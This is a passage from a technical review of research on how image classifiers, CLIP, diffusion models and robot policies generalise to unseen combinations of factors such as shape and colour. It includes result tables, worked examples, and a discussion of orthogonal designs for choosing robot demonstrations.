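For ten digits and ten colours, the theorem requires 20 combinations. The real network scored 66 percent after training on 40 combinations, and needed 80 to reach 95 percent. It needed more because the theorem assumes a representation that is already factored for both seen and unseen combinations. Training only rewards correct labels on the seen combinations, and many unfactored representations achieve that. For instance, a network can use some of its features to recognise green 0s as a unit, and those features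 don't help it recognise a blue 0. Lippl and Stachenfeld's memorisation leak is the same problem in a simpler model.

Coverage, linear factorisation and accuracy all rose together in these experiments. That fits the idea that factorisation is what makes generalisation possible, but it doesn't prove it, because nobody changed the factorisation while holding the coverage fixed. (Whether a model that generalises perfectly must have this geometry is a separate question, which researchers have studied for larger models.)

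### Starting from a pretrained network

If the difficulty is learning a suitable representation, a network that has already learned one from other data should need fewer combinations. Uselis and colleagues tested this with four pretrained networks: one trained on ImageNet labels, two from the DINO family trained on unlabelled images, and CLIP. They froze each network and used only its features.

They first applied the theorem directly, using two combinations per value to solve for the vectors and then classifying unseen combinations. No network did this perfectly, but on every dataset the best one exceeded 90 percent accuracy for at least one factor. CLIP did best on colours, and the larger DINO network did best on shapes, sizes and orientations. On the photographs of real objects, all the networks were nearly perfect on colour and less accurate on shape. So the pretrained representations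 are partly factored, to a degree that varies by factor.

They also trained small classifiers on the frozen features. For the abstract outlines, a classifier with two hidden layers reached the following accuracies, in percent:

| Pretrained network | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 55 | 65 | 75 | 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 67 | 80 | 88 | 92 |
| Large transformer, DINO | 70 | 83 | 91 | 95 |
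| Large transformer, CLIP | 64 | 74 | 79 | 84 |

Pretrained networks consistently beat the ResNet-50 trained from scratch across the datasets. The outlines were new, so pretraining is unlikely to have included the missing combinations, and the gain must come from better features. Pretraining reduced the need for combinations but did not remove it, since the accuracy of every network in the table still rose by at least 20 points between the lowest and the highest coverage.

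For the best network, a linear classifier was nearly as good as the larger one at 25 percent coverage (68 against 70) but did worse at 93 percent (86 against 95). The network had therefore encoded some information about the outlines in a form other than the simple additive one that the theorem assumes.

### One network per factor

Changing the network's design might also reduce the number of combinations it must see. A network that names both the digit and the colour uses the same features for both, so the two can become entangled. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, tested whether keeping them separate helps.

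Their factors were object category and camera viewpoint. One dataset had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions, and another had rendered street scenes with five car models from five ranges of angles. They set aside some combinations for testing, one for each category and each viewpoint, and never trained on these. They increased the number of combinations in training while keeping the total number of images constant. Because the test combinations stayed the same, the improvement can't be due to an easier test. In the design with *n* and *k*, by contrast, the test set shrinks as *k* grows.

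Accuracy on the unseen combinations rose substantially with the number of combinations in training. Accuracy on new images of the *seen* combinations fell somewhat, because each category looked more varied. This can mislead an engineer who compares training sets in the usual way, by testing on more data of the same kind, because the training set with fewer combinations would look better.

Madan and colleagues then compared a *shared* network, which uses the same layers for both tasks and splits only at the end, with two *separate* networks, one for the category and one for the viewpoint. On seen combinations, the shared network did as well or slightly better. On unseen ones, the separate networks did much better, with all five network designs the researchers tried. Doubling the width of the shared network made little difference, so the separate networks' advantage did not come from having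 more units. Networks that split partway through fell in between, and the later they split, the worse they did.

To explain the advantage, Madan and colleagues looked at individual units in the final convolutional layer. A useful unit for recognising a car model should respond to that model and ignore the viewpoint. They scored both properties on a scale from 0 to 1, where *a* is a unit's average activity for its preferred category and *b* its average for the others:

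selectivity = (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*),

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest activity for the preferred category, across viewpoints).

A unit's specialisation is the geometric mean of its selectivity and invariance. A unit whose activation averages 0.8 for one car model and 0.2 for the rest, and stays between 0.7 and 0.9 for that model as the viewpoint changes, has a selectivity of 0.6, an invariance of 0.8 and a specialisation of 0.69. Like accuracy, specialisation rose with the number of training combinations and was higher in separate networks. This link between specialisation and accuracy is a correlation, as is the link with linear factorisation.

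Separate networks help only when the data contain some evidence that the factors are distinct. If every 0 is red and every 3 is green, the factors are fully confounded, so the digit network and the colour network receive the same labels under different names, and both will probably learn the colour.

### Five thousand models

For *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets with known factors. They point out that earlier experiments gave the same name to tests of very different difficulty. Suppose the factors are size, colour and shape, and the test image shows a small blue cube. In an easy test, the training set lacks only that combination and includes small blue balls, small red cubes and large blue cubes. In a hard test, the training set has no small blue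 objects, small cubes or blue cubes, so the small blue cube shares at most one value with any training image. Other test images are closer to the training set. A small blue ball, for example, still shares two values with a small red ball in the training set.

With the numbers of training images and training combinations held constant, accuracy usually fell as the test images shared fewer values with the training images. On two of the datasets, most models were nearly perfect on the easier tests and struggled on the hardest. An engineer could easily be misled by the easy test, because a network that treats "small and blue" as a single feature can pass when small blue things appear in training but fail when they don't.

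Even in the hard test, an additive model would have enough data. In such a model, a small blue cube equals a small red ball, plus a large blue ball, plus a large red cube, minus twice a large red ball, and all four of these appear in training. So the errors come from the networks and the way they train. Training for up to 240 times as many steps made no real difference, and pretrained models generally did worse than models trained from scratch. That conflicts with the experiments with *n* and *k*, where pretraining helped. The reason may be that Camposampiero and colleagues let training change the pretrained features, while Uselis and colleagues froze them.

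Separate networks for each factor also did best here, about 21 percent better on average than the strongest single network. But they multiply the size of the model by the number of factors. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore propose *attribute-invariant networks*, in which each factor has only its own first and last layers. Each first layer produces its own version of the image. These versions pass one at a time through a large set of shared layers, and each then goes to its own output layer. The error on colour labels never changes the first layer for shape, so that layer can discard colour.

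The table compares the designs, all based on the 18-layer ResNet-18, by their accuracy in percent on unseen combinations in four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Single network | Attribute-invariant | Fully separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (photographed objects) | 41.6 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| I-RAVEN (puzzle figures) | 11.3 | 66.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D (car models and viewpoints) | 33.9 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
| CLEVR (rendered scenes) | 24.7 | 54.3 | 54.0 |

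Across all six datasets, the attribute-invariant design scored 23 points higher than the single network with 6 to 16 percent more parameters, compared with 300 to 600 percent more for fully separate networks. It saves more on model size than on computation, because the shared layers still have to run once for each factor. Like compositional risk minimisation, the design needs labels for every factor. It also doesn't guarantee that the features for one factor will be unaffected by the others, and most of the accuracies in the table are too low to rely on.

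### Dividing a scene into objects

The networks discussed so far dealt mostly with a single object. When a picture contains several, a network also has to keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. *Object-centric* networks represent a scene as a short list of vectors called slots, ideally one per object. Many researchers have expected this to help with new combinations. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does.

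They rendered scenes with three to six objects and trained a model to answer questions about them. In CLEVRTex, one of three kinds of scene, an object's shape, size and material give 192 possible objects. The researchers reserved 20 percent of these for testing and trained on scenes made from 80, 40 or 20 percent, always with 40,000 images. They compared a standard pretrained network, DINOv2, which describes an image with 256 vectors, with an object-centric version of it that compresses this description into seven slots. A second network with either two or five layers then answered the questions. The table gives its accuracy in percent on scenes made of unseen objects:

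| Objects in training | Standard, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Standard, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots helped a lot when the answering network was small. With the larger network, they were slightly worse at the highest coverage and made no difference at the lowest. The gains were largest on CLEVRTex. On MOVi-C, which uses more realistic objects, switching representations changed accuracy by less than 2 points in every setting. Slots also helped when there were few training images. They therefore seem to make information about objects easier to extract, which matters most when data or computing power is short.

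Coverage had a larger effect than the choice of representation. With the five-layer network, training on 20 percent of the objects instead of 80 percent reduced performance by 30 points with the standard representation and 27 with slots. Coverage also mattered more than the number of images. Nearly all models needed only about 16,000 images from the most varied training set to match their results with all 40,000 from the set with half as many objects.

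In a control experiment, Kapl and colleagues also replaced the image with a correct list of every object's properties, so the answering network did not have to recognise anything. After training on 80 percent of the objects, it answered almost every question about unseen ones correctly. After training on 20 percent, its accuracy was at most about 80 percent. Even a system that perfectly divides a scene into objects and properties therefore needs varied combinations in training, because the part that uses the description can memorise combinations too. Accuracy on scenes made of *seen* objects again rose as the training set became less varied, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem.

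### Networks that draw

Image generators face the reverse task of producing a picture from given factor values. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small diffusion models to draw a requested shape in a requested colour and checked the results automatically. With four shapes, eight colours and about 15,000 training images in every case, accuracy on unseen combinations was 38 percent at 25 percent coverage, 90 percent at 50 percent and 100 percent at 75 percent. Adding more images at fixed coverage did not consistently improve accuracy.

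The 38 percent is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 38 points, so a single run could have scored far above or below it.

Sethi and colleagues also varied the numbers of shapes and colours. They found that accuracy was 100 percent in every setting where each shape appeared in at least six colours on average. The rule for connecting the values of a two-factor table suggests another reading. It takes at least as many combinations as there are shapes and colours together, minus one:

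| Shapes | Colours | Combinations in training | Minimum to connect all values | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 of 32 | 11 | 38% |
| 8 | 8 | 16 of 64 | 15 | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 16 of 64 | 19 | 59% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 of 32 | 11 | 90% |
| 8 | 16 | 32 of 128 | 23 | 100% |
| 4 | 8 | 24 of 32 | 11 | 100% |

In two of the three worst settings, the training set was too small to connect all the values. In the other, which had 16 combinations of eight shapes and eight colours, connecting them was possible, but a random draw would often fail to do so. In the first row, every colour appeared in training, but with only eight combinations for eight colours, each colour came with a single shape. A model could then draw every training picture correctly by using the requested colour and ignoring the shape. When the researchers examined individual combinations in a similar experiment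 with 10,000 images, shape accuracy rose with coverage, as expected under this explanation.

If this reading is right, the generators came close to what the data allow, while the classifiers needed much more than the minimum. The generators had an easier task in one respect, because they received the shape and the colour as separate inputs and did not have to extract them from pixels. But the sweep had only twelve settings, and in half of them every value was well connected, so the results cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Connection is also not always enough. In the fourth row, one of the three runs scored 69 percent, although a random half of the table very probably connects all the values.

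Some pairs of factors remained difficult. At a nominal 75 percent coverage, models that had to draw a given number of a given shape got the shape right in 10 percent of cases and the number in 46 percent. In most of these pictures the objects touched and merged. Size and shape were also difficult, possibly because the same size setting gives a circle, a square and a triangle different areas, so the two factors interact in the picture.

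Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, studied scenes with several objects. Each task combined two attributes with ten values each, and they left between 10 and 80 of the 100 combinations out of the training data. Accuracy on the missing combinations fell as more were left out, in all three tasks: giving each of two objects its own colour, drawing a given number of objects in a given colour, and placing a coloured object in a given direction from another. Colours were the easiest to recombine and directions the hardest. With half the combinations missing, the mistakes in colour and number were mostly near misses, such as one object too many, while the mistakes in direction were scattered.

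More images of the same combinations helped here, as they often did for Kapl and colleagues, but not for Uselis and colleagues or Sethi and colleagues. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved for all three tasks as the training set grew from 10,000 to 100,000 images, though not enough to make up for many missing combinations. Scenes with several objects are more complicated than single shapes, and accuracy on seen combinations was also still improving for the counting task. A plausible explanation for the different results is that a network needs enough images to learn each factor and enough combinations to learn that the factors are separate, and that extra images help only with learning each factor.

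These results also give reason for caution about using a diffusion model to generate missing combinations for an ensemble to disagree about. The generators were least reliable when each colour came with only one shape, which is close to the fully confounded case where such images would be most useful. In a more realistic test, Jeong and colleagues asked for pairs of everyday objects that had never appeared together in training. The generator often drew only one object, or the wrong second one.

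## Image models trained on web data

Some models learn from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. These pictures surely show cows in many places, but even a collection this large may not remove the need to choose combinations, because the number of possible combinations grows faster than any collection. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) counted the words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned pictures, and found 21,718 that each occur more than 10,000 times. These words form about 236 million pairs and 1.7 trillion groups of three, so most groups of three cannot appear in any caption.

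The best-known model of this kind is *CLIP*, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. It consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training takes a batch of pictures with their captions and adjusts both networks so that each picture's vector is close to that of its own caption and far from the others. For a picture *x* and a caption *y*, the model's probability that they belong together is

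P(*y* | *x*) = exp(sim(*x*, *y*)/*T*) / Σ exp(sim(*x*, *y*′)/*T*),

where sim measures how closely the two vectors align, the sum covers all captions in the batch, and *T* controls how much small differences matter. Training also matches captions to pictures in the same way.

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", and picks the phrase whose vector is closest to the picture's. If the similarity is 0.30 for "cow" and 0.27 for "camel", and *T* is 0.01, the probability of "cow" is 95 percent. Nobody has to label factors, but CLIP learns only from what people chose to mention in captions.

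### New pairs of objects

CLIP performs well on many new combinations of objects. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested eleven CLIP models trained on between 3 million and 400 million pictures. For each model, they looked for test examples whose objects had all appeared in its training data, but never all in one picture. An object counted as present if the caption named it and an image-tagging program also found it. The model succeeded if its ten best guesses included the right picture for a caption, or the right caption for a picture.

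Depending on the training set, 17 to 44 percent of the captions contained a new combination of objects. CLIP found pictures for these captions about as well as for captions with familiar combinations. It did slightly worse on new combinations when finding captions for pictures.

Success on new combinations depended on how often each object had appeared in training. Wiedemer and colleagues summarised this with the geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their counts. If one object appeared a million times and the other 100 times, the geometric mean is 10,000. Doubling it would take 300 more pictures of the rare object or 3 million more of the common one. If this relationship holds, collecting pictures of rare objects is therefore the more efficient way to improve a model.

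The test is lenient in some ways. A photograph of a cow in a desert captioned "our holiday" does not count as showing a cow or a desert, so CLIP may have seen some of the "new" combinations. A picture with three objects also counts as new if each pair of them had appeared together but all three never had. And a model can sometimes find the right picture by recognising only the rarest object in it. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only combinations of objects, though they expect similar results for objects combined with backgrounds.

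Qu and Xie obtained a less favourable result by measuring how strongly two words go together. They used *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*)·p(*b*))].

Suppose 1 percent of 400 million captions contain "cow" and 0.5 percent contain "desert". If the words were independent, 20,000 captions would contain both. If only 2,000 do, the ratio of actual to expected captions is 0.1, and the PMI, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is −2.3. Because PMI accounts for the frequency of each word, a pair doesn't get a low score just because its words are rare.

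Qu and Xie chose 200,000 pairs, each combining an ImageNet object with something else, and used an image generator to draw them. They ranked the pictures by the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how often two things occur together relative to chance. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was 14 percentage points less accurate at naming the object in the 5 percent of pictures with the lowest PMI than in the 5 percent with the highest. Across four model sizes, the gap narrowed only from 14.8 to 13.4 points as the models grew.

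An image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, which would also lower CLIP's accuracy. This objection applies less to another experiment, in which Qu and Xie pasted a small picture of a second object, at most a tenth of the original's size, into real photographs from ImageNet. The accuracy gap between low and high PMI was still 10 points. Training CLIP further on such edited pictures reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited pictures, but changed it little on the generated ones. The model had apparently learned to ignore pasted objects without getting better at unusual pairs in general.

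The two studies' results can be reconciled because their tasks differ. In the retrieval task, the caption names all the objects, so each one helps identify the picture. In the classification task, only one object is the right answer, and the other can mislead the model. An object is also easier to identify beside things it usually appears with, so some of the gap may come from this extra help on familiar pairs. CLIP can therefore recognise objects in new combinations while still using the surrounding objects as evidence. Its drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal's unusual backgrounds is consistent with this explanation.

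### Sketches of classes seen only in photographs

For *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained their own CLIP models on smaller collections, because nobody can control what the web contains. Their factors were the object's class and the picture's *domain*, meaning its style, such as photograph, painting or sketch. In a typical case, the training set contains photographs of dogs and sketches of cats but no sketches of dogs.

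They compared four training mixtures of similar size. The table shows the mixtures used when sketches were the test domain. The last column gives percent accuracy on sketches of the same held-out classes, with the model choosing among hundreds of classes. For the final row, they added sketches of the held-out classes to the training data to show what accuracy is achievable.

| Training mixture | Other drawn and painted styles | Sketches | Accuracy |
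|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly natural images | none | none | 19.5 |
| One domain left out | all classes | none | 30.1 |
| Low diversity | none | some classes | 19.2 |
| High diversity | all classes | some classes | 28.1 |
| No gap | all classes | all classes | 44.3 |

Adding other styles raised accuracy by 9 to 11 points. When sketches of some classes were added, accuracy on the other classes fell slightly. For clipart, accuracy was 27.4 percent with the domain left out, 27.6 percent with some of its classes included, and 36.6 percent with all of them.

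An additive model represents a sketch of a dog as a sketch of a cat, minus a photograph of a cat, plus a photograph of a dog, so the partial set of sketches would have helped it. The CLIP models, like the networks trained on coloured digits, did not benefit in this way.

Kempf and colleagues suspected that the models had learned a shortcut, treating a sketch as evidence against every class not sketched in training, just as blue had probably counted against 0. To test this, they replaced the training sketches with sketches of things that were not among the possible answers, so that the shortcut couldn't favour a wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 19.2 to 27.1 percent in the low-diversity mixture and from 28.1 to 36.9 percent in the high-diversity one. The 36.9 percent is about 70 percent of the way from the accuracy with natural images alone to the accuracy with no gap in the training data.

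The replacement sketches came from a different collection, so differences in the drawings could explain part of the gain. Still, the result suggests that if an engineer has sketches for only half the classes in a task, sketches of unrelated objects may help more with the other half.

The method failed for quickdraw, a set of simple doodles. In the high-diversity mixture, CLIP recognised 50.7 percent of doodles from classes that had doodles in the training data, but only 1.7 percent of doodles from classes that didn't. Half of the training captions for drawn images named the style, which might have led CLIP to represent doodles separately from other pictures. Training with captions that never named the style brought the doodles' vectors closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on the classes without training doodles fell to 0.7 percent.

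Kempf and colleagues then found that, inside the image encoder, doodles shared fewer units and features with other pictures of the same class than the other styles did. A plausible explanation is that the network had learned to recognise doodles through a partly separate mechanism, which did not help with a class it had never seen as a doodle. This evidence is only correlational. The largest base collection also had only about 10 million pictures, though the results were consistent across collections of half a million pictures or more.

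### The geometry of reliable recombination

If the same features have to serve photographs and sketches, one can ask what the vectors must look like for a model to handle every combination. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, keep an image encoder fixed and train a linear classifier for each factor on its vectors. CLIP's phrase vectors act as linear classifiers too. They set three requirements:

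- *Divisibility*: for every combination, there are vectors that the classifiers would label with it.
- *Transferability*: classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations label all combinations correctly.
- *Stability*: classifiers trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

For factors with two values, they prove that under standard training these requirements force each combination's vector to be a sum of one vector for each of its factor values, which is the linear factorisation seen in small networks at high coverage. Switching a factor from one value to the other must also change the vector in a direction *orthogonal* (perpendicular) to the change for every other factor. The proof covers two kinds of permitted training set: any set with one more than half of all combinations, and any set made of one combination plus, for each factor, the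 combination that differs from it only in that factor. With two factors, both kinds consist of any three of the four combinations.

Consider two possible arrangements of cows and camels in a plane with coordinates *x* and *y*:

| | Square arrangement | Slanted arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| **Camel in desert** | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| **Cow in desert** | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| **Camel on grass** | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
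| **Cow on grass** | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |

Both arrangements are additive. Changing a camel to a cow always adds (2, 0), and changing desert to grass always adds (0, 2) in the square arrangement and (2, 2) in the slanted one. The two changes are perpendicular only in the square arrangement.

Standard training of a linear classifier, by gradient descent on the usual loss, tends towards the line that separates the classes with the widest margin. In the square arrangement, the line between cows and camels is *x* = 1 whichever combination is missing, and the missing one always falls on the correct side. In the slanted arrangement, the line moves:

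| Missing combination | Line between cows and camels | Label for the missing combination |
|---|---|---|
| Camel on grass | *x* = 1 | cow (wrong) |
| Cow in desert | *x* = 3 | camel (wrong) |
| Cow on grass | *x* − *y* = 1 | cow |
| Camel in desert | *x* − *y* = 1 | camel |

The line *x* − *y* = 1 classifies all four combinations correctly, and a fit required to output exactly +1 for cows and −1 for camels would produce this line from any three of them. The errors arise because training selects a line with a wider margin. An additive representation is therefore not enough to prevent them when the factors' directions overlap.

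The proof that the requirements force the square arrangement, or a rectangle, can be followed in the same example:

1. With three combinations, one animal has a single vector in training. The line with the widest margin lies halfway between this vector and the nearest point on the segment that joins the other animal's two vectors.
2. Stability keeps this line the same whichever combination is missing. Each of the four vectors is the single one in one of these cases, so all four lie at the same distance from the line. Changing the background therefore moves a vector parallel to the line between cows and camels. Likewise, changing the animal has no effect on the score for the background.
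3. Now follow the shortest path from the cows to the camels. If the cow on grass is missing, the path starts at the cow in the desert, so it can lean only towards grass. If the camel on grass is missing, the path ends at the camel in the desert, so it can lean only towards desert. The line is the same in both cases, which makes the two paths equal in length and direction, so they cannot lean at all.
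4. The path therefore joins the two animals in the desert, and by the same argument an equal path joins the two on grass. Changing the animal always adds the same vector, so the arrangement is additive. This vector is perpendicular to the line, while changing the background moves parallel to it, so the two changes are orthogonal.

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that vectors arranged this way meet the requirements. Separately, they show that linear classifiers can label every combination only if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are factors, no matter how many values each factor has.

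The paper's title slightly overstates the theorem. Suppose we move the cow on grass in the square arrangement from (2, 2) to (2.5, 2). The arrangement is no longer additive, yet whichever of the four combinations is missing from training, the animal and background classifiers still label it correctly. Only stability fails, because the line between cows and camels moves to *x* = 1.25 when the cow in the desert is missing. The exact geometry thus follows from requiring identical probabilities after retraining, and correct answers alone would allow some deviation. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. Their theory also assumes that only the classifiers are retrained, whereas developers train CLIP's encoder once, on one collection.

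They then measured how closely existing models fit, testing CLIP, SigLIP (a CLIP variant with a different training loss) and models from the DINO family. On three sets of images with known factors, sums of one vector per factor value explained 40 to 60 percent of the variation in the relevant part of the models' vectors, compared with 12 to 42 percent for an untrained network.

The models came closer to orthogonality. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel), the directions of different factors averaged about 0.1, compared with 0.32 for the untrained network. When Uselis and colleagues trained classifiers on a tenth of the combinations, models with more additive vectors were also more accurate on unseen combinations. The same pattern held when they trained on other shares of the combinations, but it is again only a correlation.

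### Questions about misleading pictures

Many models that answer questions about pictures pass the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model. Qu and Xie tested one of these models, LLaVA-1.5 (2023). On two sets of open-ended questions, it was 15 points less accurate when the words in the question and answer rarely occurred together in LAION-400M's captions than when they often did. Qu and Xie used existing questions, and those about unusual things may be harder for other reasons, so this is weaker evidence than the test with pasted objects.

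*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee et al., 2025) introduces a more direct test, SpuriVerse, built from the mistakes of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in visible sunlight, and the umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining. Umbrellas and sunshine are each familiar, but the combination is unusual.

GPT-4o got 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions wrong. Yang and colleagues had it pick out errors that a misleading feature might have caused, and 194 remained after people checked its choices. For each of these, an image generator drew ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. The researchers kept the 124 questions for which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. Each question has its original picture and the ten generated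 pictures that contain the feature.

The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the fifteen models they tested, as published in June 2025. Random guessing would score 40.7 percent.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
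| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |

GPT-4o was bound to score low on the original pictures, because the researchers chose questions it had got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative, and all fifteen were below chance. A model that merely failed to understand a picture would score near chance, so something in the pictures led the models to wrong answers. The researchers did not select the generated pictures for GPT-4o's original errors, but they did use three models' results on them to decide which questions to keep. The ordinary questions are different and probably easier, so the gap of 30 points or more overstates the effect of the misleading features.

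Only some of the 124 cases resemble a cow in a desert. In a third of them, the model made its error because of an object that usually accompanies something else, such as ski poles carried by someone walking. In a slightly larger group, the model based its answer on the most prominent thing in the picture. The scores are also dated, since developers have released much stronger models that could perform quite differently on these questions.

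GPT-4o's accuracy on the original pictures rose from 16.1 to 41.9 percent when the researchers told it to describe possible misleading features before answering. It rose to 25.0 percent when they asked it only to reason step by step.

Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on generated pictures for some of the misleading features and tested them on original pictures with other features. Accuracy rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 41.6 to 80.0 percent for Llama 3.2 11B. On ordinary questions, accuracy fell from 81.2 to 67.2 percent for Qwen and from 73.4 to 56.8 percent for Llama. Mixing ordinary questions into the training set made both the gains and the losses smaller.

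The researchers conclude that models can learn a general skill of avoiding shortcuts, and that shortcuts contribute to their normal accuracy. A simpler possibility is that the models learned to reject whichever answer looks most obvious, because in every training example with a misleading feature, the answer that the feature suggests is wrong. This would help with new misleading features and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Testing the trained models on the same questions with the misleading feature removed would help to distinguish these explanations, because a model that had learned to look more carefully should still do well.

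### Confidence on unusual pictures

A system can refer an unusual picture to a person only if the model's confidence falls. CLIP gives a probability for each phrase, and the developers of a question-answering model can read the probabilities of the words in its answer. Measuring confidence on unusual combinations should therefore be easy, but no published study seems to have done so for these large models.

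*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about everyday photographs. The model's average confidence was 0.999, and every answer had a confidence of at least 0.9, but only 55.6 percent of the answers were correct. The paper notes that the way it combined word probabilities for short answers may partly explain the high confidence. Whatever the cause, a confidence that is almost the same for every answer cannot distinguish unusual pictures from ordinary ones.

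*VL-Calibration* (2026), which trains models to give better confidence estimates, examined the wrong answers that still received high confidence. Most involved details that the model had misperceived or that were not in the picture, but in some the model's prior expectations had overridden the visual evidence. Confidently labelling a cow in a desert as a camel would be an error of this second kind.

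Qu and Xie's photographs with pasted objects would suit the missing experiment. A researcher could sort them by PMI and measure, at each level, the share of answers that were wrong but given with more than 90 percent confidence. If that share rose as the pairs became less common, a system that accepted every answer above 90 percent confidence would accept more wrong answers on unusual pictures than its results on ordinary ones suggest.

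## Robot instructions: choosing which combinations to demonstrate

Developers can collect photographs from the web in bulk, but each training example for a robot usually takes a person's time. Someone steers the arm through a task while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training on many of these *demonstrations* produces a *policy*, a program that turns camera images and an instruction into the robot's next movements. The factors here are the parts of the instruction, and each combination added to the training data takes more human effort.

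Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, studied which combinations to demonstrate. In their main task, a simulated arm picks up one of four objects, places it in one of four containers and presses one of four buttons. With three factors of four values each, there are 64 possible tasks. A simpler version without the buttons has 16. The researchers compared 55 training sets for the 64-task version. When they compared sets of different sizes, they kept the total number of demonstrations the same and made sure that every object, container and button appeared at least once. Three of the resulting policies had these success rates on tasks absent from training:

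| Tasks demonstrated (of 64) | Success on the other tasks |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 82.3% |

Success levelled off at about 16 tasks here, where an additive model needs at least 10, and at about 8 in the simpler version, where it needs at least 7. The robot policies therefore came much closer to the minimum than the image classifiers trained on shapes and colours. Like the image generators, the policies received each factor as a separate input.

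### Why one appearance of each value is not enough

Four tasks can include every object, container and button only if each object has its own container and its own button. The three factors are then fully confounded, so a policy can reproduce every demonstration by reading only the object's name. Even eight tasks are too few to determine an additive model, so some of the failures in the second row are due to missing information.

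Wang and colleagues looked at pairs of values to find out what the larger sets added. Each undemonstrated task contains three pairs: object and container, object and button, and container and button. Among training sets of the same size, success was generally higher when more of these pairs had appeared in training. The effect was strongest in sets of up to 12 tasks.

The policies trained on four tasks had apparently learned the movements but not when to use them. When the researchers briefly trained one policy further on a single demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success outside the original four rose from 0.4 to 54.7 percent. Training from scratch with the same total budget did substantially worse. The additional tasks were no longer missing from the training data, but one demonstration of each would hardly have been enough to teach the movements.

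### Building an orthogonal design

Statisticians have long planned experiments using small sets of combinations that cover every pair. In an *orthogonal design*, every pair of values from any two factors appears equally often.

Take a robot with two objects, two containers and two buttons, which makes eight possible tasks. Write +1 for the cube, the bowl and the red button, and −1 for the ball, the box and the blue button. List the four combinations of object and container, and choose the button by multiplying their two numbers:

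| Task | Object | Container | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube (+1) | bowl (+1) | red (+1) |
| 2 | cube (+1) | box (−1) | blue (−1) |
| 3 | ball (−1) | bowl (+1) | blue (−1) |
| 4 | ball (−1) | box (−1) | red (+1) |

We can check each pair of factors in turn:

- *Object and container*: all four pairs appear once, because we listed them that way.
- *Object and button*: cube and red are in task 1, cube and blue in task 2, ball and blue in task 3, and ball and red in task 4.
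- *Container and button*: bowl and red are in task 1, box and blue in task 2, bowl and blue in task 3, and box and red in task 4.

These four tasks determine an additive model. For example, the score for the missing task of cube, bowl and blue is half the sum of the scores for tasks 1, 2 and 3, minus half the score for task 4.

The design cannot reveal an effect that depends on all three factors at once. The product of the three numbers is +1 in every demonstrated task and −1 in every missing one, so a contribution proportional to that product is constant in training and changes sign in the missing tasks. For example, a cube in the bowl might block the arm's path to the blue button. The four demonstrations include the cube with the bowl, the cube with the blue button and the bowl with the blue button, but never all three together, so they would not show the problem.

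In these four tasks, the object and the container together also determine the button, so a policy could learn which button goes with each combination of object and container and ignore the button's name. Covering every pair removes only the simplest shortcuts.

### Sixteen tasks or all sixty-four

With four values per factor, each two factors have 16 pairs of values, which makes 48 pairs in total. Each task contains three of them, so at least 16 tasks are needed to cover them all. One way to build a set of 16 is to number each factor's values from 0 to 3 and use every combination of object and container once. The button's number is then the sum of the object's and container's numbers, minus 4 if the sum exceeds 3.

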